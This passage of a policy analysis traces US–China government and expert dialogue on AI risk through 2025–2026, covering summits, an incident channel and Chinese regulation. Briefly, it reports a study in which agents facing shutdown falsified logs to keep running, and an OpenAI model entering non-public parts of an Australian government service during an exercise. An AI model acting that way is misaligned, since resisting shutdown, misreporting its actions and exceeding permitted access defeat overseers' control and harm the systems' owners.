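American policy changed faster than Chinese policy. Within hours of taking office, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the basis of much of the previous administration's AI policy. Three weeks later, at the summit in Paris where the Chinese scientists launched their association, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to. The statement was mostly about development, so China's signature is only weak evidence that it was concerned about AI risk.

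The director of the American AI safety institute resigned soon after the change of president. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" but keeping many of its core functions. American funding for an international network of such institutes was less secure. Of the $11 million the United States had pledged, $3.8 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the administration largely dismantled.

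The American position changed on the new administration's first day, with new officials, as one would expect if domestic politics decided it. American climate policy had followed the same pattern. None of this suggests that American officials had learned that AI was safer than they thought. The officials who had argued in Geneva that AI might escape human control had worked for Biden, and their expertise did not bind his successor.

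American officials also became more hostile to international rules. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. At the same meeting, a Chinese vice foreign minister said AI must stay under human control at all times and warned that terrorists could misuse it. In February 2026, when the UN appointed a scientific panel on AI with two Chinese members, the American government called the panel "a significant overreach". The administration still showed interest in some catastrophic dangers. Trump and a senior State Department official both supported using AI to verify compliance with the treaty against biological weapons, though that treats AI as part of the remedy rather than the danger.

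The American retreat let Chinese diplomats present their country as the responsible AI power without giving up much, and some of their language at the UN and in Davos probably served that purpose. That motive explains less well why TC260 rewrote a technical framework for Chinese companies, or why Xi raised the subject in private.

The US government had also made it harder for the scientists to work together. The Commerce Department had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's founders, on a trade blacklist, and members of Congress proposed limits on joint AI research with China. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, Xi said the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI. The American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up.

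## The official talks of May to December 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. In Beijing they agreed to start a government dialogue on it, and in Washington they added a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The officials in charge are known to have discussed AI once, in New York in September, during a round of trade talks. It is unclear whether they held the separate session that both governments promised for November.

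### Why the talks resumed

By spring 2026 the American company Anthropic had given a limited release to Claude Mythos, an AI model with unusual hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that in April a preview version became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. A model that can break into networks by itself could let a criminal gang attack a bank or a hospital without skilled hackers. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued on 8 May that the security concerns about Mythos made this the time for a new dialogue between the US and Chinese governments. They wanted the dialogue to start by building a common understanding rather than negotiating specific outcomes.

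When the Beijing summit ended a week later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, which closely fits this fear. His remarks are reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Washington cannot achieve that aim alone because, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out the same month, Chinese models will probably soon have comparable abilities, and people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm wherever its developers are.

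This was a new position for an administration that had begun by dismissing AI safety entirely, as Gewirtz recalled in his ChinaTalk interview. The Biden administration had sent the delegation to Geneva, so the 2024 talks do little to explain why Washington returned to the subject. A new model and the attacks it made possible are a better explanation.

The fear of cyberattack that Mythos raised probably changed Washington's position on talks more than Beijing's. Chinese experts had been asking for them before Mythos alarmed anyone. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called on the two governments at Davos in January to revive their dialogue on AI, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Xi had spoken of good prospects for cooperation the previous October.

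Chinese analysts still cited Mythos. On 13 May CICIR, the think tank close to the security services, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause trouble in nuclear, biological and financial affairs. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report, which Chinese scientists had helped to produce, as evidence that AI was advancing fast, and gave Mythos as an example. Its argument therefore drew on both international expert contact and an American product.

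The unofficial dialogues may have had more effect on what the governments discussed than on their decision to talk. On 12 May Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a regular participant in the dialogue with Brookings, called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed several narrow projects, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, crisis simulations, work on shared terms, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The two presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September, and in November Bessent said he expected to exchange testing practices. But American officials proposed the channel, and hotlines have been a standard response to mistrust since the Cold War. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in Shanghai, also published a very similar list two days after Xiao. No participant has yet explained how any of these ideas reached the Treasury, if they came from the experts.

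Both governments had another reason to hold AI talks, because their presidents expected to meet up to four times in 2026 and would need something to announce. Before the Beijing summit, according to Gewirtz, American and Chinese officials were privately telling people to expect AI on the agenda, possibly with agreements on safety. Bessent then named the talks on AI, trade and investment as the three "most important achievements" of the trip.

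Some American specialists doubted that any of this reflected real concern in Beijing. McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Chinese officials would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommended a narrow dialogue with the greatest possible pressure on chip exports. If he is right, Beijing's willingness to talk is not evidence that its officials fear AI, and only pressure would make them take it seriously.

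### From Beijing to New York

Unlike Bessent, the Chinese government did not give the talks a specific target. The foreign ministry announced only that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue. On 19 May its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, added that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together to develop and govern the technology so that it served human progress, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He did not address Bessent's point about non-state actors.

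Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had come closer to describing a danger. He called for a "race to the top" on safety and said drivers should check their brakes before setting off, much as Ding Xuexiang had said at Davos in 2025. Concordia AI took Xie's remarks to mean that Beijing might discuss a wider range of safety problems than Bessent had mentioned.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but the two sides first discussed AI formally on 19 or 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the summit. Kimmel observed in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that details were still scant as the second summit approached. Earlier attempts had turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes, and a recent article in Chinese state media had accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.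 In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged the May summit almost fruitless on science and technology.

Chinese officials began saying more about loss of control before the dialogue started. In July, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Arcesati identified a remark from that month as Xi's first known use of the term about AI specifically. Unlike his January speech to the Politburo, the remark was public.

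By 10 September China's AI regulator had also warned about loss of control and about combining AI with biology, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. By 23 September, the day Xi's state visit to Washington began, the standards committee TC260 had published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The new version continued work that began long before the summits.

These statements came too early for Chinese officials to have learned about the danger from the new talks. Xi spoke two months before the delegations discussed AI, and the three days between New York and the state visit were too few for a technical committee to write a national framework. The prospect of the talks could still have had an effect. Officials who expect to negotiate over AI risk have good reason to settle their own position first, and Xi may have wanted to look like a responsible partner. But Chinese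 specialists were also watching the technology. In August Concordia AI reported that its indices of risk from leading models had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Those findings would have given regulators ample reason to worry even if Trump had never visited Beijing.

### New York and Washington in September

Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiations, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices on the weekend before Xi's visit. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), American officials proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting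 with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

It was the eighth round of the trade consultations, and most of the agenda concerned tariffs, investment and an extension of earlier trade deals. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, the usual language for such meetings. On 24 September, according to CCTV News, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that He and Bessent had held a "first dialogue" on AI within the trade consultations, which did not count the session in Geneva 28 months earlier. The spokesman also said the follow-up would take place within the trade consultations, so the ministry was not treating the new dialogue as a revival of the old one.

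The presidents approved the plan in Washington. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Beijing published its own list the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Extracts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the passages on AI have nearly the same structure. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The two teams evidently negotiated the text together.

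The Americans called the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and the Chinese called them the AI Dialogue. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Even if they did agree, the Chinese government did not use the term in its own list.

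Trump's officials use "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. Trump introduced the term because he disliked the word "artificial". Researchers ordinarily use it for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but a fact sheet about "SI incidents" does not show that the US government now expects and fears such systems. Anyone who searches American documents for signs of rising concern will have to discount the term, just as readers of Chinese documents have to check what "loss of control" refers to.

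### The incident channel

The channel was the year's only new practical arrangement. Bessent later said it would let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Some commentators compared it with the Cold War "red telephone". Lonergan called both the channel and the dialogue confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and so lower the risk that an accident escalates. She stressed that neither would restrain AI development, change the balance of power or provide a means of verification.

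The difficulty is deciding what to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents counted or how a government should respond to an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Xiao Qian had given the same warning in May.

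In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Had the service been Chinese, the American government would have faced a hard choice about whether to report a small, unintended intrusion. Reporting it would have meant admitting that an American model had entered a Chinese government system without permission. Staying silent would have left Chinese engineers to find the intrusion themselves and guess at the motive.

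An agreed threshold would also be better evidence of a shared understanding than anything the presidents have said. To write one, officials would have to agree on what an AI system must do to count as out of control. They could do this without much trust, just as the nuclear glossary recorded competing meanings side by side.

### The session due in November

In early October, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published an article on the possible agenda for the November talks, which Wallstreetcn reprinted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators said time had been very short in September and the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. The article suggested that they define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. It also suggested that they agree which incidents to report, how quickly,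 with what information, and what would follow if a government failed to report one. Finally, it suggested involving more countries.

The article was much closer to the American worries of 2024 than anything in the official texts. It discussed models going out of control or escaping, and told Chinese readers that without reports of such cases nobody could learn how the risk was changing. It drew on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and a core participant in the unofficial US–China dialogue, so in this case ideas from expert meetings reached Chinese state media fairly directly. But the article described what the negotiators could discuss, and Beijing did not publish it as an agenda.

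The foreign ministry was less forthcoming. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Beijing Daily reported that the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department. By 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) even summarised this as a new Shenzhen dialogue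 on superintelligence.

An exchange on testing could be fairly useful without requiring much trust. For example, each government could show the other how it checks whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, without revealing its own models' results. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges of this sort, though he warned that distrust could hinder it. In May, Cai had set the condition that China would not be "folded passively" into assessment systems that the United States alone had defined.

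Ambassador Xie spoke at the same dinner as Bessent. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he called for wider cooperation on trade, technology and culture, but includes no remarks by him on testing models. Beijing's summary of the September agreement had not listed testing either. Bessent may have been describing something the negotiators had agreed privately, or only announcing what the American side wanted.

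Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the afternoon of 19 November. Bessent had travelled with Trump, and He Lifeng sat in on the presidents' meeting, so the two leaders of the AI talks had a chance to hold the promised exchange. But neither of Xinhua's reports on the meeting mentions a session of the dialogue. Five days later, a caption in a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Abiri proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, the subject Bessent had expected to cover in Shenzhen.

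The presidents discussed AI that month. It is not publicly known whether their officials also met separately, who attended any such meeting, or whether anyone exchanged testing methods.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would extend the 2024 statement by the US and Chinese presidents, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

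The official reports contain no Chinese confirmation. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That could include military decisions, but Xi does not mention them. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report does not mention them either. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments had recorded the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

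Xi may have agreed to the point in conversation but not wanted to publish it, or he may have repeated his usual principle and Bessent may have taken it to mean something more specific. Bessent's wording was also loose. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions" and later of launching a "major military operation". A swarm of drones that picks its own targets after an officer has ordered the attack would violate the first version but might satisfy the third. He also said that a human must be "involved", which is a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

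If Xi did agree, the idea probably came more from earlier diplomacy than from Mythos. Fear of hackers gives a government no particular reason to promise that officers will approve its attacks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had announced in 2024 that AI weapons should operate under human oversight, and in May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed building on the nuclear statement with more detailed controls and agreed red lines. But the American government could also have been extending its own nuclear policy, so the experts' work is only a possible source.

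The two governments' statements differed throughout the year.

| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the talks (May) | Stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors | Work together on AI's development and governance |
| Name (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Risks (September) | "Risks and benefits", with no examples | The same, plus preventing "misuse and abuse" |
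| Human control (September) | Absent from the passage on the dialogue | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Plans for Shenzhen | Exchange testing practices and keep human judgement in command | No specific work announced |
| Result in Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions | Guard against safety risks; AI "always remains under human control" |

Misuse is the only danger both governments named, and they may not have meant the same thing by it. Bessent was thinking of terrorists and criminals who obtain a model. The Chinese phrase "misuse and abuse", from the readout Lonergan quotes, could cover those as well as what Beijing considers American abuse of AI. None of these summit statements names loss of control as a risk, although Xi and the Chinese regulator had both discussed it by then.

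The Chinese government mentioned human control after both the Washington and Shenzhen summits. Lonergan connects the September wording with the nuclear statement of 2024, but Chinese officials had used the general principle since 2021, so its reappearance is not a sign of new thinking. Bessent's phrase about human judgement was more of a departure for the Trump administration. It came about six weeks after the Chinese readout, so American officials may have borrowed the idea, but they could also have drawn on the Pentagon's 2022 promise of a human "in the loop".

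The Shenzhen reports offer a small example of how official accounts differ by audience. In the Chinese text, Trump lists 超级智能 (super intelligence) with farm products and energy as fields for cooperation, but the English text omits the list. Chinese officials were willing to attribute the term to Trump, while Xi continued to speak of artificial intelligence.

### Trump and guardrails

Trump's statements changed less steadily than Bessent's. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). When the White House announced the incident channel eleven days later, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says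 AI risks can be managed* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. In both September and November, Trump judged guardrails mainly by whether they would make the United States lose its lead. He has also said that whoever wins AI wins. A warning channel does not threaten the US lead, but a rule that delays a model might. Trump could therefore accept the channel and reject the rule without changing his mind about how dangerous AI is, which would be adaptation rather than learning in the terms used earlier.

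There is little reason to credit Chinese arguments for the change of tone. ChinaTechNews noted that the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics. Trump was hearing from them at home while his officials negotiated with He. If Chinese officials had persuaded Trump that AI was dangerous, he would probably also have used their argument about human control. Trump seems instead to have accepted that voters and colleagues wanted some precautions.

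Bessent went further, telling his New York audience that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. But ten days later he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. An official who sees the other country's models as a threat can support both a warning channel and faster AI development at home.

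### Who speaks for each government

The negotiators changed completely between Geneva and New York. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the Geneva teams were badly matched, because the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists. In 2026 a finance minister and a vice premier took over from the diplomats and security officials. They were better matched in rank and responsibilities, but neither is an AI expert.

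He Lifeng and Bessent both have the access that most participants in expert dialogues lack. He Lifeng was in the room when Xi met Trump, and Bessent announced the results on television. He Lifeng can put a proposal to Xi much more directly than Timerbaev could put one to the Soviet leadership. The two men have also dealt with each other repeatedly, which Johnston would expect to help persuasion. What they could pass on about AI depends on their advisers and on how much time they have for it after discussing tariffs. In September they had very little.

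In China, the agencies that have written most about loss of control are the internet regulator, TC260 and the technical institutes. None of them appears in the commerce ministry's account of the New York talks. Xinhua named Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming among the Chinese officials with Xi in Shenzhen, but not Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science and technology commission. If engineers from those agencies are privately advising He Lifeng, ideas could pass in both directions. If not, an American explanation of how a model might resist correction would reach people able to test it only through a summary by trade officials, which could lose or distort the explanation.

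The American side has a similar gap. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, not Bessent's department, sets chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Commerce moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including through data centres abroad. Bessent later played down the differences he had voiced between his department and Lutnick over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained unresolved. In October, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump had created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. If that group comes to decide American policy on AI risk, Bessent will have to persuade it of whatever he learns from He.

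Including AI in the trade talks also makes it easier to use as leverage. Carnegie discusses a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal might produce real tests and reports, but it would show only that Beijing wanted chips, not what its officials thought about AI. No agreement of this kind had emerged by late November. Bessent said that Trump was holding a "very firm line" on advanced chips, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of even the older chips they could buy.

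The question of authority is sharpest for the military understanding, which a Treasury secretary announced but generals would have to carry out. The two armed forces were negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they had agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible. The September list does not connect the memorandum with the AI channel, so an accident with an autonomous weapon could fall to either channel, and officers would need to know in advance which one to use. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

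## Whether the new wording reflects belief

In 2026 Chinese leaders said more about keeping AI controllable (可控) and about the danger of losing control of it (失控). American scientists who fear that AI systems will resist their makers use much the same words in English. But Chinese officials also use these terms for other worries, some of them unrelated to AI systems misbehaving.

### What officials mean by control

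If a Chinese ministry called a new chatbot controllable, it could mean that engineers can stop the chatbot if it starts doing things nobody asked for. It could also mean that the chatbot will not criticise the Communist Party, that hackers will struggle to break into it, or that it runs on Chinese chips, which Washington cannot cut off. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati warns that "control" can refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kimmel sees the same problem in Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI, since one government may want to protect users and another to protect its own technology industry from foreign threats.

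失控 ("loss of control") is more specific. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong when he used it in July 2026. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before his speech leaned towards a wider idea of human control, which includes people keeping their own judgement and power. By that standard, a judge who signs whatever verdict a program drafts has lost control, even if the program works as intended.

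In the same speech Xi mentioned AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and specialists have inferred a lot from the phrase. Arcesati thinks it could mean he worries that flaws in the design of models could make them behave unpredictably. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, thinks it distinguishes risks inside AI systems from risks outside them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), she argues that this overlaps with Western fears of misuse and of misalignment, in which systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Xiaomeng Lu paid more attention to where the phrase came in the speech, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in a list, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place.

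Xi may instead have been talking mainly about unreliable software, if his drafters borrowed the standards committee TC260's distinction between inherent AI risks and risks that arise from use. The committee had sorted risks this way since 2024. Its inherent risks included biased algorithms, bad training data and models that nobody can explain, and it put its one sentence about AI seizing control among the risks of use. Arcesati herself did not think the speech made clear that China's leaders fear misalignment.

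Visitors to the July conference formed different impressions of what Chinese officials mean by 安全, the word for both safety and security. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard from contacts close to regulators that in practice it means security and control of information. His colleague Paul Triolo thought the meaning was changing, and recalled a leading AI safety researcher joking that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin and colleagues do not try to reconcile the two accounts, which may concern different people. Triolo mostly describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research institutes in Beijing, while Graylin describes regulators and company laboratories.

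### Comparing official documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they collected in spring 2024. These included regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what institutions in each country say at home.

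Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones by risk or remedy, using a classification adapted from Georgetown University's AGORA. For each subject, two researchers then judged separately whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often they had disagreed, so it is hard to know how reliable the ratings are.

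They rated overlap as strong on two of eight risks: unreliable performance and users not knowing enough about a system. They rated it moderate on five and weak on privacy. One of the five was dangerous capabilities, which covers weapons, hacking and escape from human control, and the moderate rating hides some large differences.

| Danger | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Ask how much AI adds to what people can already find online | Mention the danger less; one set of tests lists hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography, as illegal content |
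| Hacking | Autonomous attacks, and AI that strengthens rival countries | AI that writes malicious software |
| Mass persuasion | Companies treat it as a dangerous capability | Rarely discussed as a capability, but rules cover algorithms that could mobilise the public |
| Self-copying and evading oversight | Widely discussed | Some evidence of concern |

Some of the wording on both sides did not last. China's TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of its safety rules for generative AI, then removed the reference from a later draft. Of the 189 American passages in the comparison, 161 came from the executive branch. Many of those came from President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded seven months after the researchers finished.

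Wasil and Durgin (2024) used a looser method in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched for public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders, starting from the Chinese terms for artificial general intelligence, existential risk and alignment. They found that experts in both countries worried about AI systems escaping human control and about "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. But they looked only for statements that acknowledged such dangers, and did not try to measure how common these views were. A search for sceptical statements could probably have produced an equally long list.

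Neither study can show that dialogue spread the shared wording. Each describes one period rather than comparing documents from before and after a meeting. People who use the same words may also have got them from the same technical papers or thought of them independently. In 2020, three years before the International Dialogues on AI Safety began, Fang Binxing, who directs a national network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, wrote that AI might come to defend its "right to survive" and fight human beings.

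In February 2024, TC260 told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Chinese scientists had attended the first of the international dialogues four months earlier and could have passed the idea on. But Siddiqui and colleagues also found that a Tencent white paper refers to model tests in the United States, so some ideas were reaching China without anyone attending a meeting.

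### Chinese rules and tests

Rules that cost companies money are better evidence of concern than the words officials use. Chinese regulators impose such rules, but mostly for other dangers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes two regulations from April 2026. One requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before work begins. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception.

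The other regulation covers AI companions and bans companies from offering virtual partners to minors. The drafters had also wanted to require a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but they gave way to industry and settled for a looser duty to intervene.

China also checks some AI services before release. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must file its algorithms and a security assessment with the internet regulator. Loke says the system concentrates on harmful and politically sensitive content, and Lu says China places only modest requirements on the underlying models. The regulator could use the same process to ask whether a model tries to copy itself or hide its actions, but so far has mainly used it to police speech.

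The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to run such tests. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results affect whether regulators approve the models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's July speech to lead to more testing before release. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted national AI laws, but in April 2026 two articles in state media argued against passing one yet.

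TC260's 90-page report on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the committee also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to step in.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that American leaders will not take Chinese warnings seriously while Chinese companies' safety practices are so weak. Its author thinks that would change if China passed a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This is a reasonable standard, but the Trump administration would not meet it either. SB 53 is a state law, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter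 #67* describes an order by Trump that aims to halt state efforts to regulate AI.

Spending would be another useful measure, since money spent on safety research cannot also be spent on making models more capable. In 2023 the scientists who met near Oxford asked leading developers to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Chinese companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how close they come to that share.

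Concordia AI has collected more than 700 technical AI safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025. A more recent paper, by researchers at a Beijing university and China Mobile, tested ten leading models on tasks that they could finish only by doing harm. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and agents facing shutdown falsified logs to keep running. Chinese officials can now get evidence that AI systems can resist control from researchers in China, including some at a state-owned telecoms company.

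### What companies have given up

In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had curbed the hacking skills of its Kimi model by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The method suits open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It is fairly easy to train such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but harder to teach it something it never learned. Moonshot also made Kimi less useful to security teams, which use the same skills to test their own networks.

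Moonshot may have acted out of concern, but it also had reason to expect new rules. In July, Chinese authorities had talked with several of its competitors about restricting foreigners' access to advanced models. In mid-October, the government proposed banning exports of technology that generates malicious code. Moonshot could hardly have retrained a large model in the days that followed, but it could have anticipated the proposal before it was announced.

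Two of the companies in the July discussions also took precautions. AI Safety in China reported that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance set up a safety department. Concordia AI, which tests models itself, found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support this. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as following government rules and gave little priority to loss of control. Several people told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese companies have more computing power, because companies short of it are more likely to cut corners on safety. This argument suits people who want chips, but the shortage does make a thorough safety test a greater sacrifice for a Chinese company than for an American one.

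### Open models and export controls

If Beijing stopped companies from releasing their best models openly, that would be strong evidence of concern, because China gains so much from these releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, publicity for start-ups and possible customers for Chinese cloud services as benefits. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that Chinese models are much cheaper to run than the leading American ones, which helps China's diplomacy. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

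Beijing has not given up these advantages. Schaefer noted that in July Xi repeated his support for open-source AI despite the safety concerns. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that the government may regulate open models according to their risk, which would let most releases continue.

The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said it partly wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But these are among 40 technologies on the list, which also includes cell therapies and solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry described the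 revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

The exemptions are better evidence of Beijing's priorities. The controls apply when a company transfers a restricted model abroad or runs it on foreign servers, but not when foreigners use it through a website or an app. Safety could justify this difference, because a company can cut off a criminal who uses its website but cannot recall a model the criminal has downloaded. But the ministry also promised simpler licences for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public, although nobody can recall those copies either. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly within six days of the proposal.

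Officials were also thinking about commercial secrets. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in July they discussed making it a national security offence to steal or leak Chinese AI technology. On the Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast*, analysts described a government trying to balance competitiveness, cybersecurity and controllability. The October draft deals mainly with competitiveness and cybersecurity. An export rule would not help anyone stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control.

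American officials have equally mixed motives for their controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. The ban made it harder for foreign hackers to use the model, but it also kept a valuable product from foreign competitors. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that after Anthropic announced the first Mythos, members of the administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent. They too were worried about cyberattacks, so in both countries the most burdensome measures have dealt mainly with people misusing AI rather than with AI escaping control.

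### Chinese models near the frontier

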